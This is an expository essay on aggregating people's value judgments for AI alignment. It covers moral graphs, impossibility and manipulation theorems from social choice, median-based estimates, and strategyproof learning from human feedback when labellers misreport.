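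Another explanation for the graph's consistency is that GPT-4 chose the direction of each story. If it only wrote stories that moved from lower to higher values in a ranking of its own, the accepted edges would all point up that ranking and could not form a cycle, however people voted.

The stories may also have produced some of the agreement. GPT-4 wrote each one to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants read a case for the edge just before they voted on it. One could defend this as deliberation, since people hear reasons and then judge them, and Klingefjord and colleagues report that 70% of participants learned something about other people's values. But someone who hears only one side may be persuaded by the writing. A developer could test this by showing half the participants a story in which a parent moves from discipline to curiosity, and the other half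 an equally polished story in which the parent moves from curiosity to discipline. If majorities approve of both changes, the votes are weak evidence about which value is wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people, and they suggest replacing GPT-4's stories with real ones from participants' conversations.

### Who chooses which pairs to compare?

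With 85 values there are 3,570 possible pairs, so 100 edges cover less than 3% of them. Many of the other pairs belong to different messages and may not need comparing. Still, the choice of pairs can decide the winner. A developer who asks the nine people about only two of the three pairs never discovers their cycle, and gets a clear ranking each time:

| Pairs in the survey | Majority edges | PageRank winner |
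| --- | --- | --- |
| A and B, B and C | B→A, C→B | Candour |
| A and C, A and B | A→C, B→A | Autonomy |
| B and C, A and C | C→B, A→C | Comfort |

If the developer asks about all three pairs, each value scores one third.

In the trial, GPT-4 looked for pairs of values in which one might improve on the other, and people are likely to agree about such pairs. They are more likely to disagree about values that aim at different things, such as obedience to scripture and personal autonomy, but those pairs seldom become candidates. This fits the definition of "wiser", which doesn't apply when someone simply starts caring about something else. Because of this selection, a high rate of agreement on the chosen pairs doesn't show that people agree about more divisive values.

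*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that methods that collect preferences must choose a useful few from infinitely many possible comparisons, which requires some theory of what values are. For instance, asking someone to weigh truthfulness against kindness might show whether they value integrity, but one has to know already that this conflict reveals integrity. A moral graph also depends on such a theory. Its designers have stated theirs openly, so critics can dispute it, but GPT-4 applied it to individual pairs of values.

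A developer could reduce this dependence by including some randomly chosen pairs. Most would probably be unrelated, which would use up votes. The developer could use the rest to estimate how often people disagree about comparisons that GPT-4 didn't select.

### Combining judgments from different contexts

Each edge in a moral graph applies to a particular context. During a conversation, a model can describe the current situation, find the matching context and follow the value that ranks highest there. If a parent begins by asking for advice and then starts to panic, the model may need to follow a different value.

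It isn't clear how much context influenced the participants. In a separate task, they saw six values and selected those they thought would be wise to use in replying to their chosen message. They selected 38.2% of the values others had written for that message and 38.3% of those written for the other two messages. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the values generalise to new situations, but people could also have produced this result by approving appealing values without thinking much about the situation. The software also picked the six values for their similarity to the participant's own, so people may rarely have seen one that was clearly out of place.

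Contexts also divide a small number of votes into still smaller groups, which tempts developers to pool them. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, show that adjusting moral evaluations for context and then combining them can overturn a unanimous verdict. In their example, a firefighting robot in a burning hospital can save only one of two rooms. The left room contains scarce insulin that many diabetics may need, and the right room contains an unconscious patient. The robot consults two moral theories. Act utilitarianism judges each action by its consequences, while two-level utilitarianism follows moral rules where it has them and calculates consequences otherwise. Both theories prefer the left room:

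| | Left room | Right room |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Act utilitarianism's score | 1 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism's score | 4 | 3 |
| Weights of the two theories before adjustment | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.4 |
| Total before adjustment | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Weights after adjustment | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.13 and 0.87 |
| Total after adjustment | 2.2 | 2.61 |

The adjustment accounts for the robot's limited computing power, which makes its predictions of consequences unreliable. Three of the four scores depend on such predictions, so the robot multiplies each theory's weight for those scores by 0.1. The fourth score, the two-level theory's score for the right room, comes from a simple rule about saving lives, so its weight is unchanged. The robot then rescales the two weights for each room to add up to one. For the left room, both weights shrank by the same factor, so rescaling restores them. For the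 right room, most of the weight moves to the two-level theory, and the right room wins.

Szabo and Modgil prove that a unanimous preference can be overturned under any method with two features. First, context can produce any set of weights for each action separately. Second, whenever one theory scores action a higher than some other theory scores action b, some set of weights ranks a above b. The proof gives nearly all the weight for a to the theory that scores it high, and nearly all the weight for b to the theory that scores it low. If both actions had the same weights, a unanimous preference would always be preserved.

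They compare the reversal to Simpson's paradox, in which one group of applicants can have a higher success rate in every university department but a lower rate overall, because more of them apply to departments that reject most applicants. They regard the violation of unanimity as an acceptable result of taking context seriously. But their example is less persuasive than the theorem because it depends on the two-level theory giving higher scores to both rooms. If we subtract three from each of that theory's scores, the left room still scores higher by the same amount, but the adjusted totals become 1 for the left room and 0 for the right. The reversal therefore requires a meaningful way to compare scores between theories.

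A moral graph contains votes instead of scores, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. Pooling the votes on a single pair can't reverse the result. If most votes in every context rank autonomy as wiser than candour, most of the pooled votes do too. But PageRank can produce a similar reversal when a developer merges the graphs of two contexts. The scores below are multiples of t, the amount each value gets from random jumps.

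| | First context | Second context | Merged graph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted edges | Comfort→autonomy, hope→candour, tact→candour | Cheer→comfort, calm→comfort, hope→candour | All of these |
| Candour's score | 2.7t | 1.85t | 2.7t |
| Autonomy's score | 1.85t | t | 3.3t |

Candour scores higher than autonomy in both contexts but lower in the merged graph. This happens because autonomy beats comfort in the first context, so in the merged graph it also gains from the support comfort received in the second, where nobody compared autonomy with comfort. Computing PageRank separately for each context avoids this but leaves fewer votes behind each result.

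### Does richer information avoid the theorems?

Klingefjord and colleagues hope that richer information could overcome the impasses of social choice theory. They base this hope on the economist Amartya Sen's diagnosis that the theory works with too little information, but leave a full argument for later work.

The trial collected much information about how values relate to one another, but used little of it to combine the votes. PageRank uses only the directed edges, not whether people accepted an edge because the second value corrected the first or because it balanced the first against another concern. That difference could matter, because a value that successfully balances candour and comfort should be wiser than both. A rule could therefore accept the edges from candour and comfort to that value together or not at all. Such a rule would give up independence for a reason that participants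 could inspect.

The current design avoids the impossibility theorems in familiar ways. It leaves some values uncompared, removes cycles after the vote and lets one value's score depend on comparisons among other values. A developer could do all of this with votes alone, without values cards.

Richer information may still make difficult profiles less common. The Meaning Alignment Institute reports cases in which a Republican and a Democrat voted for different values but agreed that a third was wiser than either. An ordinary vote between the first two would have recorded only the conflict. The theorems still apply to disagreements where no such third value can be found. For those cases, Klingefjord and colleagues suggest separate models for different groups, or another method such as voting.

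### What followed the trial?

The 2024 paper left open whether people would like a model trained on a moral graph, and said that one was being trained on a larger graph. The Meaning Alignment Institute's project page describes the larger graph as synthetic. The institute's *WiseLLama-8B*, a small language model released in 2024, also learned from synthetic conversations. A chain of prompts produced them by identifying what would be important in a user's situation and generating a reply that took it into account. The model marks which parts of its replies come from which values. But its training data didn't come from the 500 participants, so we can't tell from it how a model that followed their graph would behave.

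Later work by members of the group has broadened to institutions and markets. Edelman and colleagues argue for structured descriptions of values throughout society, and describe this family of approaches as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. In *Choice Vectors*, Watson et al. (2025) borrow the term "moral graph" for a method that is part of a system for adapting a model to one user, which avoids the problem of combining different people's judgments.

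Participants in the 2023 trial therefore expressed approval only of the process. In an appendix, Klingefjord and colleagues cite the 89% who found their value's position in the graph fair as evidence that people endorsed the winning value over their own. That is a stronger claim than the one participants were asked about. The Meaning Alignment Institute itself expects satisfaction to fall once moral graphs have consequences that some people dislike.

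### What if participants try to win?

Klingefjord and colleagues call a target robust if a resourceful outsider would find it hard to influence. To test this, they had a language model rate how ideological each participant's opening message was, then compared the ratings with participants' survey answers on whether the values they had submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about. They found no correlation, so people who began with ideological messages felt as well represented as everyone else.

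This is evidence that the interview works for sincere people with strong political views, and Klingefjord and colleagues limit their claim to such participants. The evidence doesn't measure influence on the graph, and someone who had deliberately steered the result would also have reason to say they were satisfied. A closer test would recruit a group, instruct its members to promote a particular value, and compare the graphs with and without their votes.

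The Meaning Alignment Institute hoped that manipulation would show up as cycles, because rival groups would push for edges in opposite directions. It proposed to remove the affected edges and settle those disputes in some other way. But if only one group is organised, its votes can all point the same way and create no cycle. The remedy also gives a losing group a reason to get a false edge accepted that completes a cycle, because the developer will then delete the true edges in that cycle too.

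## When does someone gain by misreporting?

It doesn't take an organised campaign to manipulate a collective ranking. Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking with the fewest total disagreements, puts candour (A) over comfort (B) over autonomy (C) in the nine-person example. Two of the nine rank B over C over A, so their last choice comes first. Suppose they report C over B over A instead:

| Collective ranking | Disagreements if both are honest | If one misreports | If both misreport |
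| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| C, A, B | 12 | 11 | 10 |

If both misreport, the group ranks autonomy first, which is their second choice. If only one does, the two rankings tie. One misreport can still change the result, whichever way the developer breaks ties. If ties go to the ranking C over A over B, the first misreport is enough. If ties go to A over B over C, one misreport is enough in a group that already includes someone who sincerely ranks C over B over A.

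The misreports also hide the majority cycle in the honest rankings. The reported rankings have a clear majority order of C over A over B, so a developer who sees only the reports has no reason to suspect anything.

### Rules that pick a single winner

Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) proved the best-known theorem about misreporting. It covers rules that pick one winner from people's rankings. If voters may hold any ranking and at least three options can win, then under every rule except a dictatorship, there is some combination of rankings where a voter can get a winner they prefer by misreporting.

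Under plurality voting, each of the nine people names one value, and candour wins with four votes, against three for autonomy and two for comfort. Comfort's two supporters can gain by naming autonomy instead, which then wins by 5 to 4.

When a vote picks one winner, we can easily tell who gains by misreporting, because each voter's ranking shows which of two winners they prefer. Dokow and Falik (2018) point out in *Models of Manipulation on Aggregation of Binary Evaluations* that this is not clear when the result is a whole set of judgments. For example, if someone ranks B first, C second and A third, we can't tell from that whether they would rather the group adopt the order A-B-C or C-A-B.

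### Opportunities and incentives

In *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2005) define two conditions. A rule is non-manipulable if nobody can bring the group's verdict on an issue into line with their own view by misreporting. This condition concerns only opportunities, not preferences. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting, given some account of how their preferences relate to their judgments.

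The two people in the example have an opportunity to manipulate the result, because their misreports make the group accept an edge they agree with, that autonomy is wiser than candour (A→C). But the group now also drops another edge they agree with, that comfort is wiser than autonomy (C→B). Eckert and Herzberg (2009), in *It all depends on independence*, stress that an opportunity on one proposition doesn't guarantee an incentive, because using it may leave the person worse off overall.

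### Why non-manipulability requires independence and monotonicity

Dietrich and List prove that a rule covering every profile is non-manipulable exactly when it is independent and monotonic. The theorem holds for any set of propositions, even if the group's judgments are incomplete or inconsistent. The proof for value graphs follows.

Under independence and monotonicity, misreporting can't overturn a group verdict you disagree with on any edge. If you change only what you say about other edges, the same people support this one, so by independence the verdict stays the same. If you change your report on the edge itself, you add your support to the verdict you dislike, and by monotonicity added support can't overturn it.

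**If the rule isn't monotonic, someone can gain by misreporting.** In some profile, the group accepts an edge but would reject it if one more person supported it. If that person sincerely rejects the edge, they can defeat it by claiming to accept it.

**Without independence, there is an opportunity.** In this case two profiles have the same supporters for an edge but different verdicts.

1. Change the first profile into the second by replacing one person's report at a time.
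2. At some step the verdict on the edge changes, although the person whose report we replaced takes the same view of that edge in both reports.
3. One of the two verdicts matches that view. If the person's honest report is the one that leads to the other verdict, they can gain by submitting the alternative.

The last argument needs a rule that covers every profile, because the mixed profiles along the way must be allowed.

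Impossibility theorems about consistency therefore become theorems about manipulation. Dietrich and List consider rules that cover every profile, always give complete and consistent judgments, and are responsive, meaning that no verdict is fixed in advance. On a path-connected agenda, such as the rankings of three or more values, they prove that only dictatorships are non-manipulable:

1. A non-manipulable rule is independent and monotonic.
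2. It also respects unanimity. By responsiveness, the group accepts a given proposition in some profile. Replace each person's report with one that accepts it. No replacement removes a supporter, so the group still accepts the proposition when everyone does.
3. On a path-connected agenda, these three conditions force a dictatorship.

A dictatorship is non-manipulable because the dictator already gets their way and nobody else has any influence. Without a responsiveness requirement, some absurd rules are also non-manipulable. For example, no judge could manipulate a rule under which the court votes on whether a contract was valid but always finds that the defendant kept it and owes nothing.

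Eckert and Herzberg trace the Arrow-type and Gibbard–Satterthwaite-type theorems for judgments to a single property, under which the group can start accepting a proposition only if at least one person has also started accepting it. They prove that this property is equivalent to independence and monotonicity together, though it sounds like a minimal form of respect for people's opinions.

### What this leaves for value graphs

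The quota rules are exactly the anonymous, independent and monotonic rules, so they are also exactly the anonymous rules that are non-manipulable. Under majority voting, none of the nine people can get a result they prefer on any edge by lying about that edge or another. But the only quota rule with quotas from one to nine that guarantees transitivity is the intersection rule, which returns an empty graph in this example.

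Giving up anonymity doesn't help much. By the Oligarchy Theorem, any unanimous and grounded rule that guarantees transitivity is either an oligarchy or not independent. Oligarchies can't be manipulated, but under every other such rule, someone can gain by misreporting in some profile. The manipulable rules include Kemeny's rule, the ranked agenda rule, and supermajority voting followed by adding the edges that transitivity requires.

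A developer who needs only an acyclic graph has more options. With nine people and three values, a quota of seven rules out cycles and cannot be manipulated. However, the model may still have to act on one value. If everyone submits a ranking and the developer uses the graph to pick a single value, the whole procedure is a single-winner rule, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies whenever at least three values can win.

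Deleting cycles after a majority vote makes it especially easy to gain by misreporting. Suppose one of the two people who put comfort first actually ranks comfort over candour over autonomy. If everyone reports honestly, the majority ranking is candour over comfort over autonomy. This person objects to the edge that puts candour over comfort, which seven of the nine people support. By moving autonomy above candour in their report, they create a cycle, and the developer deletes all three edges. This removes the edge they object to, but also two edges they agree with.

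Rules that follow the majority whenever it is consistent limit the opportunities for manipulation. Dokow and Falik observe that nobody can gain by misreporting under such a rule if the majority verdicts are consistent both before and after the misreport, because the rule then behaves like majority voting in both cases. So a person acting alone can manipulate Kemeny's rule only if the majorities form a cycle or contain a tie, either before or after the misreport.

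### Closeness to a person's whole view

Whether people would use an opportunity depends on what they want. For the two people who rank B over C over A, the misreport has these effects:

| What they care about | Honest result: A, B, C | After both misreport: C, A, B | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which value comes first | Their last choice | Their second choice | Gain |
| Autonomy above candour | No | Yes | Gain |
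| Comfort above autonomy | Yes | No | Loss |
| Number of pairs ordered their way | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | None |

The last row measures closeness by Hamming distance, as Kemeny's rule does. People who care equally about every pair have no reason to misreport here, but people who care more about the order of autonomy and candour than about the order of comfort and autonomy do have a reason.

Dietrich and List start from a weaker idea of closeness. One result is at least as close to your view as another if it agrees with you wherever the other does. A preference respects closeness if you never prefer the less close result. When each result agrees with you on an issue where the other doesn't, you may prefer either. They prove that a rule is strategyproof for all such preferences exactly when it is non-manipulable. If someone has an opportunity to manipulate the result on an issue, they will take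 it if they care only about that issue. If nobody has such an opportunity, misreporting may lose you agreement on some issues but can't gain it on any, so an honest report gives a result at least as close to your view.

This doesn't contradict the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, even though quota rules meet the condition. Endriss and colleagues explain that the theorem applies when people can have any preferences over the possible outcomes, whereas here each person's judgments restrict what they can prefer.

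A developer can also ask for less. Dokow and Falik distinguish three kinds of manipulation:

- A partial manipulation gains agreement on at least one issue, whatever happens on the others. Non-manipulability rules out all of these.
- A Hamming manipulation increases the number of issues on which the group agrees with the person.
- A full manipulation gains agreement on at least one issue and loses it on none.

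Kemeny's rule prevents full manipulation for rankings and for judgments generally, given a fixed way of breaking ties. Suppose a misreport would change the result from R to R′, and R′ agrees with you on every issue where the two differ. Your honest report already gives R′ as much support over R as any report could, so if R′ doesn't beat R when you report honestly, it can't do so under any misreport.

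Hamming manipulation is harder to prevent. With three values and suitable tie-breaking, Kemeny's rule still does so. Lederer (2026), in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, shows that it can fail with four. In this example, the fourth person swaps B and C:

| Person | Reported ranking | Disagreements with D, A, B, C | Disagreements with C, D, A, B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A, B, C, D | 3 | 4 |
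| 2 | C, D, A, B | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | D, B, A, C | 1 | 4 |
| 4, honest | B, C, D, A | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | A, D, C, B | 2 | 3 |
| Total, all honest | | 13 | 14 |
| 4, misreporting | C, B, D, A | 5 | 2 |
| Total after the misreport | | 14 | 13 |

The result changes from D, A, B, C to C, D, A, B. The fourth person's honest ranking matches the new result on three of the six pairs, up from two.

Lederer proves that other rules besides Kemeny's have this problem. With five or more values and an even number of people, no anonymous and unanimous rule that always returns a ranking is strategyproof for people who want Hamming closeness. The same holds with four values if the number of people is a multiple of four. A survey of 500 people meets both conditions. Lederer used a computer to find the core of the proof, which covers about 200 profiles, and confirmed the theorem with the proof checker Isabelle.

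The theorem doesn't cover groups with an odd number of people, and some rules satisfy all three conditions with four values and three or five people. But those rules must sometimes depart from a majority ranking. Lederer also proves that with four or more values and nine people, no strategyproof rule always adopts the majority ranking when there is one.

Rules that treat people unequally can do better without being dictatorships, though not by much. Dokow and Falik describe one that copies the first person's judgments on every issue except the last, where it follows the second person if the result is consistent. Nobody can misreport to bring the result closer to their own judgments in Hamming distance, but seven of the nine people would have no say.

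If some manipulation is unavoidable, a developer might at least want to limit how much anyone can gain from it. Lederer measures the gain by counting the pairs of values on which a person agrees with the result, then dividing the count when they misreport by the count when they are honest. A rule's incentive ratio is the largest possible value of this ratio. For ten values, which form 45 pairs, it is between 35 and 45 under Kemeny's rule. In the worst case, someone who would agree with the result on only one pair by being honest can therefore raise that number to at least 35 by misreporting. Under Borda's method and other rules that give points for places in a ranking, the ratio has no upper limit, because someone who would agree with the result on no pairs by being honest may be able to gain some by misreporting.

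The best of the rules Lederer analyses ranks values by the worst position anyone gives them. Its ratio is eight for ten values. However, one person can push any value down by ranking it last, and in a large survey nearly every value may be someone's last choice. With the nine people, each of the three values is already someone's last choice, so all three tie.

### People who care about reasons or conclusions

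In the court example, judge 1 accepts only that the contract was valid, judge 2 accepts only that the defendant broke it, and judge 3 accepts both claims. Premise-based voting makes the defendant pay because each claim has a majority, although judges 1 and 2 think the defendant should not pay.

Suppose judge 1 cares only about the verdict. By voting that the contract was invalid, judge 1 creates a majority against validity, and the defendant doesn't have to pay. Judge 2 could get the same verdict by voting that there was no breach. Under conclusion-based voting, neither has any reason to lie, because the court votes only on whether the defendant must pay.

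Dietrich and List call people outcome-oriented if they care only about the group's verdict on the conclusion, and reason-oriented if they care only about its verdicts on the premises. Premise-based voting is strategyproof for reason-oriented people. Each premise has its own majority vote, so a false vote on one premise can only move that verdict away from the voter's view and doesn't affect the others. Judges might be reason-oriented because their findings on the premises set precedents for later cases.

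Some advocates of deliberative democracy favour premise-based voting because they think collective decisions should follow from collectively accepted reasons. They often assume that participants are reason-oriented. If that assumption is wrong, premise-based voting gives people an incentive to lie about their reasons.

For outcome-oriented people, the two procedures can lead to the same conclusion. Under premise-based voting, whatever the other judges do, a judge who wants damages does best to accept both premises, and a judge who opposes them does best to reject both. If everyone votes this way, each premise has as many supporters as the conclusion, so the majority view on the conclusion determines the verdict. In the example, judges 1 and 2 reject both premises and the defendant wins, just as under conclusion-based voting. Dietrich and List prove this for any number of premises, and for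 decisions that require only one of several premises to hold.

The stated reasons can still be badly wrong. The court would find that the contract was invalid and that the defendant kept it, although a majority believes the opposite on both points. A developer who used the same procedure to write an AI assistant's policy could get the conclusion most participants wanted but reasons that most of them reject. This matters if the assistant applies those reasons to new cases.

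Strategic voting can also prevent a bad result that honest voting would produce. In Nehring's example, honest premise-based voting awards damages that all three judges oppose. If the judges are outcome-oriented and vote strategically, they all reject every premise and the court awards nothing.

### Numerical judgments and the median

When people report numbers, a misreport can help someone even if it moves the collective figure only part of the way to their own estimate. Dietrich and List (2026) therefore count it as an opportunity for manipulation if someone can move the figure toward their honest estimate by misreporting.

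Averaging lets almost everyone gain by misreporting. In one example, three experts' estimates of GDP per worker average 103,000 euros. The second expert's true estimate is 87,000, and reporting 39,000 instead brings the average down to exactly 87,000. The same expert can't gain by misreporting if the median is used. The median is 106,000, so reporting any figure below that leaves it unchanged, and reporting a higher one moves it further from 87,000.

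Dietrich and List prove that any non-manipulable rule covering every profile must satisfy independence and the numerical version of monotonicity, which averaging violates. The exact requirements for non-manipulability are slightly stronger than these two:

- The rule is independent.
- If someone's estimate moves closer to the collective figure, that figure stays the same.
- If someone who agrees with the collective figure changes their estimate, the figure doesn't move further in that direction than they did.

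The median meets all three, and so do other quantiles, such as the estimate a quarter of the way up the sorted list. Unlike the median, these quantiles treat high and low estimates differently, which a cautious developer might want when people are estimating risks.

However, separate medians can contradict one another, as they do in the GDP example. Dietrich and List extend their impossibility theorem for such connected issues to manipulation. They show that any rule with a universal domain and consistent results can be manipulated if it satisfies both anonymity and pairwise neutrality.

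One remedy is to take medians only for productivity and employment, then multiply them to get GDP. The result is consistent, and nobody can manipulate either median in their favour. But someone who cares about GDP can still gain by misreporting. The two medians imply a GDP of 2,756 billion euros, well below the second expert's honest estimate of 3,393 billion. If this expert claims that productivity is 116,000 euros, the median rises to that figure and GDP to 3,016 billion. Like judge 1, the expert has misreported a premise to improve the conclusion.

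Separate medians are also consistent if, for any two people, one gives estimates at least as high as the other's on every issue. With an odd number of people, one person is then in the middle on every issue, so the medians are that person's estimates, which are consistent. The three experts don't fit this pattern, because the one with the lowest productivity figure has the highest employment figure.

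Dietrich and List conclude that the median performs reasonably well overall. It needs only an ordered scale, so it works for grades such as "unlikely" and "likely". A few extreme answers barely change it. With an odd number of people, it is also the only value that one majority considers not too high and another considers not too low.

Dietrich and List also show that the median becomes almost certain to be exactly right as the group grows, provided that people's errors are independent and each person has a less than 50% chance of overestimating and a less than 50% chance of underestimating. Contradictions between medians then disappear, because the true values are consistent. They call these assumptions very unrealistic, since shared evidence can mislead everyone at once. Under weaker assumptions, larger groups still do better, but their accuracy usually stays below some limit. The argument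 applies to value comparisons only if those comparisons have correct answers.

### Does computational difficulty protect a rule?

To gain by misreporting, someone has to find a misreport that works. Researchers have asked whether finding one can be too hard in practice, even when the theorems show that one exists.

Premise-based voting seems promising because its results are easy to compute. Endriss and colleagues prove that deciding whether someone can manipulate it is NP-complete, assuming that the person wants Hamming closeness. Their proof hides a puzzle in the conclusion:

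1. One of three people accepts the conclusion "q, or both r and F", where q and r are premises and F is a complicated formula built from other premises.
2. This person accepts q, but the other two reject it. The group can then accept the conclusion only if it accepts r and a combination of premises that makes F true.
3. The person has the deciding vote on r and on all the premises in F. They can manipulate the result exactly when some combination makes F true, and finding out whether one does is a standard NP-complete problem.

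The agenda also contains enough copies of the conclusion that winning it outweighs the losses on the premises. All the difficulty comes from F. With two premises, as in the court example, a judge can see how to manipulate the vote without calculating anything.

Kemeny's rule for judgments is harder still to manipulate. According to *Complexity Results for Manipulation, Bribery and Control of the Kemeny Procedure*, manipulating it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, as are bribing participants and adding or removing issues to get a preferred result. For problems this hard, even checking whether a proposed misreport would work can require solving an NP-complete problem.

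These results are weak evidence of protection in practice because they concern the worst case. No known method quickly finds successful misreports in every possible survey, but a method could still find them easily in most surveys. The Kemeny paper warns that manipulation may be easy in restricted settings, and Endriss and colleagues caution against reading too much into such results.

With Kemeny's rule, there is another reason to doubt that computational difficulty prevents manipulation. Part of the difficulty is in computing the result, which the developer also has to do. If the developer's software can handle the survey, a participant with similar software and a good estimate of the other reports can test different misreports. With three values, there are only five misreports to try. With ten, there are more than three million, but only nine of them swap two neighbouring values, and one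 such swap was enough to gain in Lederer's example.

Uncertainty about what others will report probably protects a survey better. The two people in the nine-person example gain only because candour would otherwise win and autonomy is close behind. If the close contest were between comfort and autonomy, the same misreport could defeat their favourite. A developer can preserve some of this uncertainty by not publishing partial results while people are still reporting, though participants in a repeated survey can learn from earlier rounds. Dietrich and List also note that some people care about being truthful as well as about the outcome.

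A large survey protects better against individuals who misreport than against groups. In the example, each misreport reduced the gap between the two leading rankings by two disagreements. If the gap were 100 in a survey of 500 people, at least 51 of them would have to make the same swap to reverse the order for certain. They could do so by following a shared instruction to put autonomy above comfort, without having to solve a hard problem.

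## How far can training be protected against strategic feedback?

Labellers who help to train a model can also misreport, and a large dataset doesn't always dilute the effect. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) work out how much harm one labeller can do and what must be given up to prevent it. In their model, a labeller's reward from an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features, and each labeller has their own weights. The developer wants answers with a high total reward across all labellers. Honest labellers choose between answers according to the Bradley–Terry model, using their true weights, while strategic labellers choose as if they had other weights.

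### One labeller against two existing methods

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that two earlier methods for learning from labellers who disagree aren't strategyproof: Pessimistic Social Welfare, which maximises a cautious estimate of the total reward, and MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the reward of the worst-off labeller. In their example for the first method, labeller 1 cares only about the first feature and labeller 2 only about the second, each with a weight of 1. Labeller 1 then pretends to dislike the second feature, with a weight of −1.

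| | Answer a | Answer b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Features | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.75 and 0 |
| Labeller 1's true reward | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Labeller 2's true reward | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
| Labeller 1's pretended reward | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total after the misreport | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The method switches from a to b, and labeller 1's true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF if labeller 2 has a weight of 0.5 on both features. When both labellers are honest, the worst-off labeller gets 0.5 from a and 0.375 from b, so MaxMin-RLHF picks a. After the lie, labeller 1 seems to get nothing from a, so MaxMin-RLHF picks b if it must choose a single answer.

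One labeller can also eliminate nearly all of a group's welfare by misreporting. Suppose ten labellers each have a weight of 0.1 on the first feature, and an eleventh has a weight of 1 on the second. Answer a scores almost 1 on the first feature and 0 on the others. Answer b scores 0.01 on the second feature and almost 1 on a third, which nobody cares about. Honest reports give a total of about 1 for a and 0.01 for b. But if the eleventh labeller claims to care only about the third feature, b's reported total can slightly exceed a's. The group then loses 99% of its welfare, while the eleventh labeller gains 0.01. Replacing 0.01 with a smaller number can bring the loss as close to 100% as one likes.

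A developer could rescale everyone's weights to the same overall size, so that each person's squared weights add up to one. This would prevent the disaster, because the ten labellers would then outweigh the eleventh. But the manipulation in the table would still work, because labeller 1's false weights would become about 0.71 and −0.71, and b would still win by 0.53 to 0.5.

### What any strategyproof method can lose

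Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that with k labellers, every strategyproof method gets at most about 1/k of the best possible total in some cases. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem:

1. Give each possible answer a feature of its own, so that labellers can rank the answers in any order.
2. Suppose a strategyproof method always did better than 1/k. It would then amount to a strategyproof voting rule under which at least three answers can win. By the theorem, that rule is a dictatorship.
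3. Suppose the dictator's favourite is worth 1 to the dictator and almost nothing to anyone else, while the dictator's close second choice is everyone else's favourite. The dictator's favourite has a total of about 1 and the second choice a total of nearly k, so the method does no better than 1/k after all.

Choosing at random doesn't help, because Gibbard later proved that every strategyproof lottery is a mixture of dictatorships and votes between two fixed options. Suppose each of ten labellers values a different favourite at 1, a shared compromise at 0.99 and everything else at almost nothing. A randomly chosen dictator always picks their own favourite, which is worth about 1 to the group in total, while the compromise is worth 9.9. If there are many possible answers, a vote between two fixed ones will rarely include the compromise.

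The loss arises because a method can find the compromise only by using what labellers say about their second choices. Each labeller can then make their own favourite more likely by claiming that the compromise is worthless. If everyone's favourite is worth 1 and no reward is negative, the bound can't be much worse than 1/k, because a dictatorship achieves a total reward of at least 1 out of a possible k.

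### Taking the median of separate estimates

The method that Kleine Buening and colleagues propose gives up a little strategyproofness and assumes more about the answers. They call it Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where an MLE (maximum likelihood estimate) is the set of weights that makes a labeller's observed choices most probable. It has four steps:

1. Estimate each labeller's weights from that labeller's comparisons alone.
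2. Put a margin of error around each estimate, which shrinks as the labeller makes more comparisons.
3. For each feature, take the median of the labellers' weights. Because the weights are uncertain, this gives a range of plausible medians.
4. Choose the model that does best under the least favourable of these medians. This caution keeps the model away from answers that look good only because the data say little about them.

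To see why the median matters, suppose nine labellers have these weights on how much detail a reply gives about a patient's prognosis:

| Labellers' weights | Mean | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest: −3, −2, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The first labeller reports −30 | −1.8 | 2 |

A labeller can appear to put a weight of −30 on detail by always choosing the less detailed reply, however small the difference. This one person makes the model avoid detail if training uses the mean of the labellers' weights, but achieves nothing if it uses the median, just like the expert with the low productivity estimate in the GDP example.

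If the model can adjust each feature independently, the best policy maximises features with positive weights and minimises those with negative weights. Only the sign of each median weight then affects the policy, and no labeller can change that sign in their favour by misreporting. The method would therefore be exactly strategyproof if labellers could state their weights directly.

It is only approximately strategyproof because the developer has to estimate the weights. An unlucky sample can give a labeller's weight the wrong sign, so someone may gain by exaggerating to make sure that the developer reads it correctly. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no labeller gains more than

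C · κ · √((d + log(k/δ))/n),

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per labeller and C is a constant. The number κ is large when a labeller's comparisons say little about some of the answers that a model might give. Exaggeration that keeps the right signs does no harm to the group, since it only makes the signs easier to read.

The total reward can fall short of the best possible for two reasons. The median may differ from the mean, which costs at most about √(d/k), and the estimates contain errors, which cost at most about k√(d/n) when coverage is good. Ignoring logarithms, the bounds change like this:

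| Change | Limit on one labeller's gain | Loss from using the median | Loss from estimation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 times as many comparisons each | Half | Same | Half |
| 4 times as many labellers | Same | Half | 4 times |
| Both | Half | Half | Double |

Recruiting more labellers can thus weaken the overall guarantee unless each one also makes more comparisons. Halving both kinds of loss takes four times as many labellers and 64 times as many comparisons from each. These are upper limits, and the numbers actually needed may be much lower, because Kleine Buening and colleagues show only that a loss of about √(d/n) is unavoidable.

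The method avoids the 1/k bound by assuming that the model can vary every feature independently. In the proof of that bound, each answer has its own feature, so more of one feature means less of another. Many real features also conflict. For example, a reply with more detail about a prognosis is usually less brief. The method also assumes that rewards are weighted sums of known features and that the developer knows which labeller made each comparison.

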